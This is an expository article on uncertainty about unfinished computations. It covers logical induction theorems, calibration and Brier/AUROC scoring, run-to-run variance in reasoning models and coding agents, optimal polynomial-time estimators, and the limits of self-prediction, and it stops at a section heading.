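# Uncertainty about one's own unfinished computations in reasoning AI systems

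## What it means to be uncertain about a computation one has not finished

A reasoner, human or machine, is uncertain about an unfinished computation when it knows exactly which calculation to carry out but does not yet have the result. Two bodies of theory deal with this kind of uncertainty. The theory of logical uncertainty comes from logic and from agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised reasoning agents. Probabilistic numerics comes from statistics and numerical analysis, and its methods return a probability distribution over the answer to a numerical problem, with a spread that represents the work not yet done. Researchers now also run experiments in which they ask language models to forecast their own work before doing it. The results have practical value for people who oversee AI systems, since a system that could predict where it will fail would be much easier to supervise.

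*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will output. In its example, a computer with one input wire and one output wire runs a short program that computes the 87,653rd decimal digit of π and prints whether that digit is odd or even. Someone who knows the algorithm may still not know the output, either because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see or because, even with no hidden input, they have not worked out what the program does. The paper calls uncertainty about the coin empirical and uncertainty about the digit logical. Thinking can resolve only the logical kind, since the reasoner can calculate the digit but has to look at the coin. Logical uncertainty is therefore uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, including the output of a known program. A pending computation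 is one that is fully specified but whose output the reasoner has not yet obtained.

A reasoner who has not computed a digit of π can be uncertain about it even if others have already computed it. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) credits the companies StorageReview and Micron with computing 314 trillion digits in nearly 110 days on one server. Other digits are unknown to everyone. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit, which is far beyond what anyone can compute. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one in ten, although, as Yuan points out, nothing random is happening. Similarly, if nobody has tested a large number N for divisibility, the prime number theorem suggests a probability of about 1/ln N that it is prime. For a hundred-digit number, this is roughly one in 230,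 which seems a much better guess than one in two, even though the number is already either prime or not.

### Why standard probability theory forbids it

These guesses are sensible, and standard probability theory does not allow them. The proof takes two lines:

- If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because B holds in every case in which A holds.
- The rules of arithmetic imply every true claim about a digit of π, so if the rules have probability 1, the claim has probability 1 too.

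A false claim about a digit gets probability 0, by the same argument applied to its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a perfect Bayesian (someone who holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule) must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. This assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* argues that a bettor cannot just assign 50% to "odd" and carry on as before. Suppose the digit is in fact even. Then "odd" contradicts arithmetic, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. A bettor who gives "odd" a probability of one half and still accepts every logical implication must value the bet at half a billion dollars or more. To avoid this result, the reasoner has to change either its probabilities or the logic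 it applies to them.

This uncertainty extends well beyond arithmetic. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that knows the true physics and initial conditions of its universe but can work out the consequences only very roughly. It can identify the right universe and still be unsure about nearly everything that will happen there. The same problem affects ordinary hypothesis testing. Judging how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis requires knowing how probable the hypothesis made that observation, and working this out may itself take a long computation.

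The statistician Leonard Savage helped found the theory of personal probability, which treats probabilities as a person's own betting odds. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he complained that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if that costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could include the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the difficulty applies to logical consequence in general. Philosophers have since answered Savage in several ways. The most developed formal answer is the logical inductor, a sequence of probabilities for logical sentences that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit without limit.

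Even before choosing a theory, one can judge some beliefs about an unrun program to be better than others, by standards that don't require finishing the computation. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a program that takes a number and returns a number. A reasoner that has not run it on the input 7 should not give 100% to both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1", since the two exclude each other. A reasoner that was almost sure, without grounds, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9 would be suspect. A reasoner is also unreliable if claims it considers 30% likely turn out true 80% of the time.

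### Output, correctness and time

A reasoner can be uncertain about three aspects of its own unfinished work: what the output will be, whether it will be right, and how long it will take. It can easily be confident about one and uncertain about another. A careful clerk about to add a long column of figures may be 95% sure of getting the right total and know within a minute when the job will be done, but have almost no idea what the total will be. A mathematician searching for a counterexample may be fairly confident of what the search will turn up but unable to say when.

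Correctness differs from the other two because it needs a standard outside the computation. The parity program will print a definite answer even if the programmer made a mistake, but that answer may then not be the parity of the 87,653rd digit. One can assume that the theory's idealised programs are correct. For a machine that reasons its way to an answer, correctness is usually the main thing in doubt, though the other two are in doubt as well. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark built on repeated runs, points out that the same model using the same strategy on the same task can follow different lines of reasoning, reach different answers and incur different costs from run to run.

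### What is still open before a reasoning model starts

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. From the prompt and the text so far it computes a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding rule, usually a weighted random draw, picks one. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, write the whole process as

y = f(P(x, θ)),

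where x is the prompt, θ the model's weights, P the token probabilities that result and f the decoding. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out a long chain of thought, its intermediate working, before it gives an answer. The training rewards a correct final answer and, as *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes, takes no account of whether the steps were valid. Within one chain the model may take up several candidate solutions and drop them again, a point that Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, make about the difference from ordinary language models. A rollout is one sampled run of this kind, from the first token of reasoning to the final answer.

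When someone asks such a model, before it begins, whether it will solve a problem, the answer is subject to two kinds of uncertainty. Sampling uncertainty is about which rollout the decoding will draw, and computational uncertainty is about what a given rollout will produce. One can separate them by imagining that all the random draws were made in advance and written in a list, ω. Given x, θ and ω, the rollout is a deterministic computation with an output as definite as a digit of π, so any remaining doubt is computational. Without ω, even a logically omniscient forecaster could not name the answer the model will give. It could give only p, the probability that a random rollout ends in a correct answer. Real forecasters don't know p either, because computing it requires a sum over every chain of thought the model might write, which nobody can carry out in full.

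Ou and colleagues trace a model's uncertainty to four sources: the input, the weights, the token probabilities and the decoding. They attribute differences between chains of thought to the accumulated effect of these sources over many steps. All four are sources of variation in the output. When a rollout's random draws are already listed, its output cannot vary, but one may still be uncertain what it will be. The four sources do not account for this uncertainty, which is the part that resembles uncertainty about an uncomputed digit of π.

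Sampling uncertainty is large in practice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with ten runs per task for each configuration. DeepSWE-preview, an open model tuned for coding, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 37.4% of them. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies. Devstral-2, a larger model running in a simple software loop, was more consistent, but its results still varied considerably. It solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% every time.

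Runs can differ even at temperature 0, the setting in which a model always takes the most probable token. Removing the sampling in this way fixes ω in principle, but rounding in the arithmetic, parallel hardware and the grouping of requests on a server are enough to make runs diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues saw one model's success rate range from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten identical evaluations at temperature 0. The list ω therefore has to include these effects, which neither the model nor its user can see.

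Repeating a run several times gives an estimate of the sampling part of the uncertainty. Del and colleagues measure it as self-consistency, the share of K rollouts that agree with the most common answer. But each extra rollout requires another full chain of thought, so a forecaster that relies on them has to complete the computation several times to predict it. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a model that makes the same mistake on every run has perfect self-consistency.

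### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if, of the claims they give probability p, a fraction p are true. The claims need not involve chance. For example, if someone gives each of a thousand remote digits of π a 10% probability of being a 7, they are calibrated if about a hundred of those digits are sevens. Calibration can still amount to little, since this forecaster cannot tell which digits are sevens. Discrimination measures how well a forecaster's confidence separates true claims from false ones.

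Researchers mostly use three numbers. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The Brier score goes back to a method for checking weather forecasts in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In the form that University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives, it is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome,

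Brier = (1/N) Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²,

where fₜ is the stated probability and oₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and solves 40, and two forecasters have predicted the result of each attempt.

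| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 40% on all 100 problems | 80% on 50 problems, 10% on the other 50 |
| Problems solved | 40 of 100 | 38 of the 50 at 80%, 2 of the 50 at 10% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.113 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Forecaster A's single group has 40% confidence and 40% accuracy, so its ECE is zero. B forecast 80% for a group with a 76% success rate and 10% for a group with a 4% success rate, and these gaps of 0.04 and 0.06 average to an ECE of 0.05. A is better calibrated, but B's forecasts would be very useful for deciding which 50 problems to hand to a human expert, while A's would be no use because they do not distinguish between problems.

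Pairing each of the 40 solved problems with each of the 60 unsolved ones gives 2,400 pairs. B ranked the solved problem higher in 1,824 pairs, tied the two in 552 and ranked the solved problem lower in 24. Ties count as half, so B's AUROC is (1,824 + 276)/2,400 = 0.875. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Always forecasting the overall success rate gives a score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is A's score. B's two groups have success rates 0.36 above and 0.36 below the overall rate, which lowers its score by 0.36² ≈ 0.130. B's miscalibration raises the score by the average of 0.04² and 0.06², about 0.003, giving 0.113.

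AUROC is limited too, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. If B had said 51% and 50% instead of 80% and 10%, the AUROC would still be 0.875, but the ECE would rise to 0.355 and the Brier score to 0.247, slightly worse than A's. Del and colleagues chose AUROC because the numbers that models state are often on the wrong scale even when their order is informative. All three measures also cover only the forecasts that a model makes. *ReFIne* (2025), which treats an AUROC above 0.7 as strong, discarded one high value because the model had stated a confidence for fewer than 7% of its answers.

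Forecasts about a rollout that nobody has drawn yet also have a limit on how well they can score. On a task with success probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and a forecaster who states p exactly has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), half the disagreement rate. If repeated runs over a set of tasks disagreed in 20% of pairs, a forecaster who knew every success probability exactly would still score 0.10 on average. Anything above that floor is the forecaster's error, which more computation could in principle remove.

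Current models can fall far short of the limit. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares pre-confidence, the probability of being right that a model states before it starts reasoning, with post-confidence, which it states after it has reasoned and answered. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.791 for post-confidence and 0.500, which is chance level, for pre-confidence. The 95% interval on the pre-confidence figure is ±0.092, so there could be a weak signal, but not one close to forecaster B's.

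## What the theorems on logical induction guarantee

Whether any reasoner could forecast its unfinished work well is partly a mathematical question. Garrabrant and colleagues studied it for an idealised reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day. They judge the probabilities by whether anyone can make money betting against them. This test follows an old argument for the ordinary laws of probability: people whose probabilities break the laws will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. In full, the argument requires the reasoner to be logically omniscient, because a bookmaker can win by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues restrict the bookmakers to strategies that a program can compute quickly.

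### A market in mathematical claims

The reasoner has access to a slow source of proven facts, called the deductive process. By day n this process has output a finite set of sentences, Dₙ, and the sets only grow. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. If a program stops, a record of its run amounts to a proof of what it outputs, so the true claim about its output eventually appears in Dₙ, though this may take a very long time if the computation is long.

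Each day the reasoner also publishes a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence. The price Pₙ(φ) is the probability the reasoner gives the sentence φ on day n. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so at a price of 75 cents it makes sense to buy if φ is more than 75% likely and to sell if it is less likely.

Each trader is a program that takes the day number n and outputs a formula for turning all the prices up to and including that day's into buy and sell orders. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to output the formula grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It can therefore run for longer each day, but still not long enough to finish the hardest computations it bets on. The formula must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in price can change the order only slightly, so a trader cannot place a large buy order at 49.99 cents and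 a large sell order at 50 cents.

Many of a trader's shares will be in sentences that the deductive process has not yet settled, and it is not obvious what these are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every world that is still plausible. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If Tᵢ stands for the trades of day i, including the cash paid or received, a trader's record consists of the values

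W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

for every day n and every world W that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum, while its possible winnings grow forever. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, so the trader risks another 50 cents each day. Once the proof appears, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader gains 50 cents a day.

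A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither sentence separately. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### Selling sevens at 20 cents

Suppose the nth sentence claims that digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7, and the deductive process settles it on day 10ⁿ. The example uses remote digits because on day n a trader has enough time to compute the nth digit. Assume that a tenth of these remote digits are sevens and that no efficient method can pick out a subsequence in which sevens are more or less common. A market that prices each new sentence at 20% then charges twice the right price.

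A trader that sells a share collects 20 cents and owes $1 if the digit is a 7. Over 1,000 settled sales it collects $200 and pays out about $100. A trader that sells one share every day is right about the digits, but it does not meet the definition of exploiting the market because its worst plausible loss grows without limit. On day 1,000 the deductive process has settled only three of the sentences. Even if none of those three digits was a 7, there is a plausible world in which the other 997 all are, and in that world the trader has lost $997 − $200 = $797. By day 1,000,000 the worst plausible loss is nearly $800,000.

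In their proof, Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by never letting the trader have more than one unsettled share in total. The trader sells a share on day 1, waits until day 10 for the result, then sells another, and so on. An unsettled sale can cost it at most 80 cents, and settled sales bring in an average of 10 cents each, so its winnings grow without limit. (The trader in the proof also reduces its orders gradually as the price approaches the right one, which keeps its strategy continuous.) This trader exploits any market that keeps charging 20 cents, so a logical inductor must eventually stop doing so. A trader that buys instead of selling rules out a price of 5 cents in the same way, so in the long run the price must stay near 10 cents.

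The long run can be very long. On day 10, the trader sells a share about digit number 10¹⁰, which the deductive process settles on day ten billion. The trader then makes its third sale, which is not settled until a day whose number has ten billion and one digits. A particular market may find the right price much sooner because of other traders, but this argument does not show that it must.

### Setting prices that no trader can beat

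Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by giving an algorithm that computes one. Its existence is not obvious because the prices and the trades depend on each other.

They begin with a single trader. If V is a list of prices, let T(V)[φ] be the number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at those prices, with a negative number for sales. The algorithm considers the adjustment

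fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ])),

which raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, within the limits 0 and 1. Because the trader's strategy is continuous, so is the adjustment. Brouwer's fixed point theorem then guarantees that there are prices that the adjustment leaves unchanged. At these prices the trader can be buying a sentence only if the price is already $1, and selling it only if the price is already zero, so it cannot profit in any world. For example, if a trader orders 0.1 − V(φ) shares of a sentence about a digit, the adjustment settles at V(φ) = 0.1, where the trader orders nothing. Without continuity there might be no such price.

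A program cannot always write down the exact fixed point, but it can search through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The trader's total gain therefore never reaches $1.

To deal with every trader at once, the algorithm combines them into one. It lists all programs together with all polynomial time limits, and a program that exceeds its limit on some day simply makes no trade that day. For each trader k on the list and each whole number b, it makes a copy with a budget, scaling down the trades so that the copy cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. The combined trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm, is

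Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (trader k with budget b),

where trader k joins on day k. The budgets limit the firm's total losses to Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × b = $2. On each day the algorithm works out what the firm would do and sets that day's prices against it.

Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploited these prices. One of its copies would have a budget large enough never to restrict it, so that copy's winnings would have no limit. The firm holds a fixed fraction of the copy, and all its other members together can lose at most $2, so the firm's winnings would have no limit either. But the algorithm sets the prices so that the firm gains less than $1, so no such trader exists.

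### Calibration without finishing the computation

The theorems on calibration follow from the exploitation criterion, so they hold for every logical inductor. Each is about a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write out efficiently and that the axioms either prove or refute. Claims about pending computations often meet both conditions. Writing "program g outputs 0 on input n" takes almost no time, however long g would take to run. The theorems concern Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth sentence on day n, which may come long before the deductive process settles that sentence.

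To check calibration one has to choose which forecasts to count. A weighting does this by giving each day i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total so that the check never runs out of forecasts. The weights must be efficient to compute from the day number and may depend continuously on the prices so far. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true, in the sense that the axioms prove it, and 0 if they refute it. The average bias up to day n is then

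Bₙ = Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

with both sums running over the days i ≤ n. The main results are:

| Theorem | Further condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring unbiasedness | None | Bₙ returns arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If it converges, it converges to 0. |
| Simple calibration | The weighting picks out the days when the price is between a and b, tapering off near the two ends. | The weighted frequency of true sentences has a limit point between a and b, inclusive. If it converges, it converges to such a point. |
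| Unbiasedness from feedback | The weighting uses only days f(1) < f(2) < …, and a program can determine whether the sentence of day f(n) is true in time at most proportional to f(n + 1). | Bₙ converges to 0. |
| Learning pseudorandom frequencies | Under every allowed weighting, the frequency of true sentences converges to the same number p. | Pₙ(φₙ) converges to p. |

In the feedback theorem, f must also satisfy f(n) > n and take time at most polynomial in f(n) to compute.

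Simple calibration is a special case of recurring unbiasedness and is weak by itself. If too few of a reasoner's 80% claims have turned out true, it can improve its calibration by giving 80% to claims it knows are true, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out. Recurring unbiasedness makes this much harder because it covers every subset of forecasts that an efficient weighting can pick out, including the claims the reasoner should have been sure of.

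These two theorems guarantee convergence only conditionally because a good forecaster can have a bad record. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each cluster are all true if a certain very remote digit of π is even and all false otherwise, with a different digit for each cluster. A reasoner who cannot compute the digits should give each sentence 50%. But each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so once it is complete, more than 90% of all the sentences so far share its truth value. The running frequency of true sentences therefore swings between above 90% and below 10%, and the reasoner looks well calibrated only on the occasional days when it crosses 50%.

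The feedback theorem avoids this problem by counting a forecast only if there was enough time to find out how the previous counted forecast turned out. This might allow only one forecast within a cluster whose digit nobody can yet compute. The average bias of the counted forecasts goes to zero, whether or not the frequency of true sentences converges.

The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies is stronger in another way, since it gives the right value for each late price, not just for an average. If no efficient weighting can find a subsequence of the remote digits in which sevens are more or less common than one in ten, the price of each new sentence "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%. These prices have no discrimination, but no efficient method could have any here. A more general version allows the right probability to vary. If the prices and an efficient program together determine a probability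 pₙ for each sentence, and no pattern remains in the errors, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches pₙ. The weightings that test for patterns in this version may place only a limited total weight on the days between a forecast and a later date set in advance. This restriction lets the theorem cover the clusters too, so the price of each clustered sentence approaches the right value, 50%.

Both versions assume that the sequence is unpredictable to efficient methods. They do not prove this about π or about any other computation.

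### Whether a program will stop, and when

The theorems, including those on calibration, apply to sequences of claims about how long computations will take in the same way as to claims about outputs. This is because the axioms can settle a claim such as "program g, on input n, stops within 10ⁿ steps", since running g for that many steps gives the answer.

Predicting whether a program will ever stop is harder, because no algorithm can decide this for all programs, as Turing proved. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor still learns halting patterns. If a sequence of programs and inputs is efficient to write down, and every program in it stops on its input, then the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "the nth program stops" converges to 1, however long the programs run. A reasoner could achieve this by assuming that every program stops, but a second theorem rules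 out that strategy for logical inductors. If the axioms prove that each program in a sequence runs forever, the corresponding probability converges to 0.

Some programs run forever, but the axioms can't prove that they do. The reasoner's probability that such a program will eventually stop remains above zero even in the limit, because the axioms don't rule it out. But the reasoner does learn not to anticipate halting. If none of the programs in the sequence stops, and f is any function that a program can compute, however fast it grows, then the probability on day n that the nth program stops within f(n) steps converges to 0. The reasoner thus ends up treating these programs much like ones that stop only after an enormous time, and the difference matters little for planning.

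### What is missing

All these results describe what happens as n goes to infinity. When Garrabrant and colleagues write that a reasoner learns a pattern in a timely manner, they mean that for any margin of error there is some day N after which the probability assigned to the nth sentence on day n stays within that margin. They put no limit on how large N can be. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its probabilities are changed on any finite number of days. For example, it would still be a logical inductor if every probability were set to zero on day 23. Knowing that a reasoner is a logical inductor therefore guarantees nothing about its probabilities on any particular day.

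No algorithm can compute, for every theorem, how long its price takes to come within a given margin of 1. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and margin ε and compute a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. One could then decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second tries smaller and smaller margins, looking for a later day than the computed one on which the price is still 1 − ε or less, which would show that φ is not a theorem. If φ is not a theorem, its price has a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. One of the searches would therefore always finish. But because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory that can describe all computations.

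This proof rules out a single computable timetable for all sentences. It leaves open whether useful timetables exist for narrower classes, such as claims about programs with known time limits. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as a possible source of open problems. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a later presentation of the theory, again gives results about the limit, showing that prices converge to a coherent probability distribution.

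The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice. To set one day's prices, it tries lists of fractions one after another and tests each list against every assignment of true and false to the sentences that the trading firm might trade. With only 100 sentences, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, about 10³⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff's theory of induction, an uncomputable ideal for predicting observations. Practical methods that combine many predictors share that theory's basic idea. They suggest that a market of very fast traders with approximate prices might reason well in a limited domain, but present this as a question for experiment.

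The reasoner also does not choose what to compute next. The deductive process outputs theorems in its own order, and the algorithm cannot focus on a question that matters, such as Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes). Logical induction provides probabilities to use before the thinking is finished, but it does not answer Savage's question about how to account for the time and effort that thinking takes.

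### When results arrive too late to learn from

Long delays can greatly slow learning, as they did for the trader that had to wait until day ten billion for its second result. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies this problem separately from logic. The learner observes the results of small computations and predicts larger and larger ones, so the wait between a prediction and its result grows without limit.

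In the usual theory of learning from expert advice, a learner relies most on the forecasters in a pool with the best record. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best forecaster in the pool, and a good learner's average regret per prediction goes to zero. When delays in feedback are unbounded, even an optimal forecaster's average regret may not go to zero. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show this with an example built from coins, modeling outcomes as random so that each has a correct probability.

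A fair coin determines the first outcome, a second coin the next ten, a third the next hundred, and so on. The learner must predict all the outcomes a coin determines before seeing how that coin landed. Loss is the squared error, as in the Brier score, so the best forecast is always 50%, with a loss of 0.25 per prediction. The pool also contains two forecasters that are always certain, one of heads and the other of tails.

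After four coins there have been 1,111 predictions, and the 50% forecaster has lost 277.75. The fourth coin accounts for 1,000 of these predictions, and whichever way it landed, one of the gamblers predicted all 1,000 correctly. That gambler has lost at most 111 on the earlier coins. The 50% forecaster, though optimal, therefore has a regret of at least 166.75, or 0.15 per prediction. Its average regret is also at least 0.15 at the end of every later coin, so it never goes to zero. Other learners have the same problem, because keeping up with both gamblers would require leaning towards the correct side of every coin, and with fair coins any learner is bound to lean the wrong way infinitely often.

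Giving later predictions less weight, so that each coin counts about equally, works for the example but fails if the clusters grow much faster, say to 10^(10^k) outcomes for coin k. Fitting the weighting to each environment would amount to telling the learner the answer in advance. The problem also doesn't depend on real randomness. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor describe a physics simulation in which large environments contain many chaotic parts that behave alike. A forecaster that makes extreme guesses about those parts will sometimes be right about all of them at once, and will then look better than a forecaster with accurate probabilities.

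Their algorithm, EvOp, waits until a pair of forecasters disagree by more than a set margin and records that prediction. It ignores the pair's later predictions until the result arrives, then looks for their next disagreement. In the coin example, a gambler is tested against the 50% forecaster at most once per coin. The gambler's expected loss on each test is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the 50% forecaster, so it falls steadily behind. EvOp scores each forecaster by its worst comparison with any rival, adjusted to favour those early in the list, and follows the one with the best score.

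The guarantee is weaker than vanishing average regret. Suppose a forecaster in the pool is Bayes-optimal on some subsequence, meaning that its predictions there minimise expected loss given everything observed so far, and that the results will all arrive eventually with probability 1. On that subsequence, the difference between EvOp's loss and this forecaster's loss converges to zero. If the best forecaster in the pool is good but not Bayes-optimal, EvOp guarantees nothing. Convergence is also extremely slow. After nine coins, the learner has made 111,111,111 predictions but has at most nine independent tests for comparing a gambler with the 50% forecaster.

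Logical inductors depend on the same idea. The seller of sevens waited for one result before making the next sale, and the feedback theorem counts only forecasts that are far enough apart. The coin example also applies to scoring forecasts of long computations. If a thousand pending results all depend on one unknown fact, they provide about as much evidence of calibration as a single result, and a bold forecaster can score better than an accurate one by luck.

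### Inductive coherence and optimal estimators

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, propose a simpler standard for probabilities that improve over time. It requires three things of the probability Mₙ(φ) that a reasoner gives to φ at stage n:

- The probability of a contradiction converges to 0.
- If a program can list sentences φ₁, φ₂, … quickly, and each provably implies the next, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
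- If a program can quickly list triples of sentences of which provably exactly one is true, the three probabilities at stage n converge to a total of 1.

*Logical Induction* proves that every logical inductor learns to give high probability to any sequence of theorems that a program can list quickly, even if the proofs become enormously long. A logical inductor also learns to give equal probabilities to sentences that are provably equivalent. Both results constrain its beliefs about unfinished computations.

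The conditions are weak because they constrain only provable relations between sentences, not frequencies. Inductive coherence requires the probabilities of a remote digit's ten possible values to approach a total of 1. A reasoner that gave 91% to "7" and 1% to each other value would satisfy this requirement, though its probability for "7" would be badly wrong.

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, sets logic aside and starts from scoring. In Kosoy's example, a friend sees a car with the number 7614829 and offers 10 to 1 odds in your favour that the number is composite. By the prime number theorem, about 6% of numbers of this size are prime. Since this one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, the estimate rises to 0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or about 22%, and the bet is worth taking. (The number turns out to be 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses.)

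Kosoy's definition makes precise what the best such estimate would be. Take a yes-or-no question about numbers or other inputs x, and for each size k a probability distribution from which the inputs come. Let χ(x) be 1 if the answer for x is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

E[(P(x) − χ(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − χ(x))²] + ε(k),

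where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of k. The quantity on each side is an expected Brier score, so no efficient program can have a noticeably better score on large inputs. If a question is so hard that efficient programs can do no better than guess, the constant answer ½ is optimal. Kosoy also proves a form of calibration. If the estimates fall between a and b on a large enough share of inputs, the frequency of "yes" on those inputs is also between a and b, up to an error that vanishes as k grows.

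Unlike logical induction, this approach needs a distribution of questions, and it covers less. Kosoy doubts that a claim such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, since nobody knows whether or when a bet on it could pay out. A claim that a given number is prime is different, because testing it takes a predictable amount of time. Most pending computations whose running time one can bound in advance are like the primality test.

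An optimal estimator can exist without a usable method for finding it. Proving that a program is optimal requires proving that no efficient program can beat it, which is usually very hard. Kosoy shows that, under a looser error condition, every problem has such an estimator if the program may receive a short hint for each problem size, but the hint essentially identifies the best program. The more practical result covers problems for which one can efficiently generate random examples with answers that are right on average. The estimator tries every program up to a certain length on a large set of these examples and uses the one with the smallest squared error. It learns to forecast a hard case from many similar cases with known or estimated answers, and it is calibrated on average over cases of that kind.

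## What a reasoner can consistently predict about itself

Some computations depend on a forecast of their own result. Suppose a program D looks up the probability that a forecaster has given to "D outputs 1". If this probability is below one half, D outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. A forecaster who is certain of either answer will be wrong, and even a forecast near 50% misses the outcome by at least one half, which gives a Brier score of at least 0.25. More computing power would not help, because D already takes almost no time to run once the forecast exists. Anyone whose forecast D does not read can predict its output perfectly. Turing's proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem uses a program of the same kind, which stops exactly when the supposed algorithm predicts that it won't.

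Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about how well a logical inductor can predict itself despite this obstacle. The theorems assume axioms strong enough to describe any computable function. A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program, so claims about its future prices are claims about pending computations, and it assigns prices to these claims too.

### Present beliefs

The introspection theorem concerns a reasoner's knowledge of its own current probabilities. Take a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can list efficiently, and let ψₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is between a and b". (The bounds a and b may change from day to day and may depend continuously on the prices.) For any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero, there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that:

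- if Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the interval by more than δₙ, then Pₙ(ψₙ) > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the interval by more than δₙ, then Pₙ(ψₙ) < εₙ.

When the price of φₙ is well inside the interval, ψₙ is true, and a record of the inductor's calculations will eventually prove it, so a trader could profit if the price of ψₙ stayed well below $1. The reasoner therefore learns what it currently believes, except when a belief lies very close to one of the bounds. The theorem applies to a sequence of such claims. For a single φ on a single day, the reasoner may not yet have learned how ψ relates to its own prices.

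### A sentence about its own price

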